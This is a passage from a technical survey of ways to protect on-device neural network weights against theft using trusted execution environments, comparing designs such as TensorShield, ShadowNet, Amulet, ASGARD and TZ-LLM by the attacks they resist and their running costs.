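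Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that putting all the private additions in the TEE causes too much traffic between it and the rest of the device. Their system, *AegisGuard*, shields only the most sensitive additions and prunes the ones it shields. The paper reports that a thief's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding, and that the system runs two to three times faster than earlier methods with a quarter of the TEE memory. This leaves some of the privately trained weights readable, so security depends on choosing the right ones to shield.

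### Choosing the weights a thief would miss

TensorShield makes this kind of choice for a network that has already been trained. Sun and colleagues rank its tensors, which are blocks of weights such as all the filters of one convolutional layer. For each tensor $k$ with $n$ weights, they calculate

$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i^k}\,\Delta w_i^k\right) \times \left(1 - \cos\!\big(f(M_{\text{vic}}^k),\, f(M_{\text{pub}}^k)\big)\right).$$

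The absolute value of the first factor measures how much the latest change $\Delta w$ to the tensor's weights reduced the loss, averaged over those weights. Averaging keeps a large tensor from ranking high just because of its size. The second factor compares the private model with a public one using $f$, which is Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that influenced the decision. If the two heat maps match, the cosine is close to 1 and the score is close to zero, because the thief could get the same ability from the public model.

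For example, one tensor might have a first factor of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.95, while another has a first factor of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.4. Their scores are then 0.04 and 0.18. The first tensor did more to reduce the loss, but the second is more worth hiding because a thief can't download anything like it.

The score only ranks the tensors, so Sun and colleagues decide how many to hide by simulating the surrogate attack. They hide the top-ranked tensors, start training the surrogate, and compare its initial loss and how quickly that loss falls with the same figures for a fully hidden model. If the surrogate learns too quickly, they hide more tensors. This comparison needs at most 20 rounds of training instead of the usual 100. Once enough tensors are hidden, they try to protect a smaller share of each one. TensorShield also masks the activations picked out by the Jensen–Shannon test when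 they cross between the normal and secure worlds.

Across four networks and four datasets, the attacker's copies were on average 1.03 times as accurate as the whole-model baseline, and membership inference matched its baseline.

Sun and colleagues also compared running times for ResNet18 on their HiKey 960 board. Occlumency runs the whole model in the TEE, while GroupCover disguises the linear layers and runs them outside it.

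| Photographs | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| STL-10, 128 by 128 pixels | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels | 3.821 s | out of memory | 0.863 s |

The security results are less impressive than they look. TensorShield keeps hiding tensors until the simulated thief is within one percentage point of the baseline, and Sun and colleagues then test it with the same kind of thief. The procedure therefore aims for a result near 1.00, and reaching it is little evidence of protection against a thief who has ten times as many labels or who writes chosen numbers into the hidden parts. In the ResNet18 case described earlier, TensorShield hid about 8% of the weights. The other 92%, which private training also changed, stay readable.

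The same objection applies to DarkneTZ, whose choice of layers was also based on particular attacks. TensorShield at least tests each model instead of assuming that the same layers always matter. The provider has to repeat that test after retraining, and Sun and colleagues tried it only on convolutional networks.

For the two datasets with larger images, TensorShield saves time by disguising some critical tensors and running them on the GPU in the normal world, so its security there depends partly on the disguise.

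### Disguising the weights that leave the TEE

ShadowNet, an earlier design, disguises all the linear layers. It transforms the weights and shuffles the filters, and the TEE reverses the effect on each result before computing the non-linear steps. Li and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights using a public model, even though ShadowNet is designed to hide far more than one final layer. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the stolen copy reached 78.51% accuracy, higher than against DarkneTZ and close to the result with no protection.

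The public model helps the thief because fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. Suppose a public filter is (3.1, 3.9), fine-tuning turns it into (3, 4), and the disguise doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it to another position. Doubling doesn't change a filter's direction, so the cosine between (6, 8) and the public filter is still 0.9996, compared with 0.04 for an unrelated filter such as (4.1, −2.8). The thief can therefore match the disguised filter to the public one. Dividing (6, 8) by the ratio of the two filters' lengths, about 2.01, gives (2.99, 3.99), almost exactly the private weights.

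In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned this similarity of direction into a general attack and tested it on four language models and five disguises. They report that the attack broke every existing lightweight scheme and recovered the private weights with more than 98% accuracy. Their proposed defense also changes the directions, and has 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in Intel's TEE.

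Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, report a statistical flaw in existing protection methods and cover the weights with a denser mask. Their method needs no retraining and gives a stealing accuracy of 0.94 times the reference level, with a running time 1.49 times that of the unprotected model. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, still describe existing schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure.

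A new disguise for the weights that resists the previous attack may still fail against the next one. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the proposed defences for on-device models address theft of intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attack papers do, so many defences have had little outside testing.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, offer a mathematical proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. For a linear layer, the principle is to multiply the weight matrix by secret random matrices on both sides. If the TEE stores $PWQ$ outside and turns the input $a$ into $Q^{-1}a$, then

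$$(PWQ)(Q^{-1}a) = P(Wa).$$

The next layer's disguise can cancel $P$, so the calculation continues without returning to the TEE. Non-linear steps make this difficult because the order matters. If $z = (3, -2)$ and the matrix $P$ adds the second number to the first and keeps the second, replacing negative numbers with zero before applying $P$ gives (3, 0), but doing it afterwards gives (1, 0). Amulet handles these steps by placing the numbers in a larger shuffled matrix, doing the calculation there, and reducing the result to its original form.

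Amulet runs the whole model outside the TEE in disguised form, and each prediction enters the TEE only twice, once to disguise the input and once to restore the answer. Mao and colleagues found that protected models, from ResNet-18 to the language model GPT-2, took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones, which was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. Amulet suits existing models better than TEESlice does because the TEE prepares the disguise in advance, without retraining the model.

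On a phone, the attacker knows the real input and sees its disguised version. Mao and colleagues include such attackers in their threat model and allow them unlimited queries with inputs of their choice. If the proof holds under these conditions in an actual implementation, Amulet protects the weights much better than final-layer shielding. But Amulet is new enough that the failure of earlier disguises is still relevant.

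Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, point out that many of these disguises also don't work with models compressed to store each weight in fewer bits, as models for phones often are.

### Running the whole model in isolation

The remaining option is to keep all the weights out of the normal world. For a small classifier, this may already be fast enough. Occlumency took 0.3 seconds to run all of ResNet18 on a CIFAR-100 photograph, using only the main processor. At one byte per parameter, the whole AlexNet in the running example takes about 2.5 MB, which fits in the DarkneTZ board's existing secure memory. A photo app that sorts a few pictures at a time would gain little from leaving five of the six layers readable.

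Larger models need the phone's accelerator. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs the model in a protected virtual machine, a software computer that the phone's main operating system can't inspect. A small hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, gives this machine direct access to the accelerator. The manufacturer's existing driver works there unchanged, whereas TrustZone systems would have to adapt or rewrite it.

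Moon and colleagues built the system on a commercial Rockchip processor. Sometimes the accelerator can't perform an operation, and control briefly passes back to the normal operating system. By grouping these operations, they reduced the interruptions for one object detector from 13 to 2. A prediction with that detector took 1.36% less time than in the unprotected version, which was their best result.

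ASGARD protects against software attacks but not against someone who tampers with the hardware. That matters when the thief owns the phone, though most of the TrustZone designs exclude physical attacks too. ASGARD also depends on TrustZone being secure, because software in the secure world can read the virtual machine's memory. A flaw like the one in Widevine could therefore also expose a model protected by ASGARD.

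TZ-LLM keeps the model in TrustZone. The largest language model in its tests, Llama-3-8B, takes up about 8 GB even with one byte per weight. Reserving that much secure memory permanently would leave too little for other apps, and setting it aside only when needed is slow. On Wang and colleagues' test board, setting aside the memory took up to 4.2 seconds, loading the weights 4.1 seconds and decrypting them 0.9 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt on the main processor alone then took another 164 seconds.

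TZ-LLM can overlap these steps because a language model always uses its layers in the same order. If there is room, it also keeps some of the first layers in secure memory between uses. To share the accelerator, Wang and colleagues leave most of its driver in the normal world and put only the part that starts secure jobs in TrustZone. That part has about 1,000 lines of code, while the full driver has more than 60,000. Besides delaying the first piece of text, protection slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3 to 4.9%.

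On suitable hardware, these systems remove the technical reason for splitting a model of up to eight billion weights. They protect much more than DarkneTZ does but add a moderate delay. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* still describes running an entire state-of-the-art language model in a TEE as impractical and calls partial shielding the mainstream approach. Both can be true because the most capable models have far more than eight billion weights.

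Most app developers can't deploy TZ-LLM or ASGARD, because both need changes to system software that normally only the device's manufacturer can install. Arm has designed an extension, the Confidential Compute Architecture, that would provide isolated virtual machines without TrustZone's limits, but Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no hardware with it was available. A developer who has to support the phones people already own may still need to split the model or disguise its weights.

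The table compares the designs with DarkneTZ.

| Design | What it hides | What stays readable | What the researchers tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Final layer | All earlier private weights and their activations | Membership inference; others later tested theft | About 3% more processor time |
| eNNclave | Private final layer | Public weights and their activations | Accuracy, in the test by Zhang and colleagues | 34% lower accuracy |
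| TEESlice | Private slices and all activations after masking | Public backbone | Theft and membership inference on five image classifiers | 4.95% of computation in the TEE, new masks for each prediction, retraining |
| TensorShield | Selected tensors, about 8% of weights in one case | The other private weights | The same two attacks on four image classifiers | 0.12 to 0.86 s for ResNet18, plus a simulated attack for each model |
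| ShadowNet | Original form of the linear layers | Disguised weights | Theft; Li and colleagues recovered 95% of the weights | 150 to 160% more running time on the HiKey board |
| Amulet | Original form of every layer | Disguised weights and activations | Speed and accuracy, with a proof of secrecy | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected running time |
| ASGARD | Whole model | Answers only | Speed, with an analysis of software attacks | Almost no delay, but a modified hypervisor |
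| TZ-LLM | Whole language model | Answers only | Speed, for models of up to eight billion weights | 5 to 28% longer wait for the first text, and modified system software |
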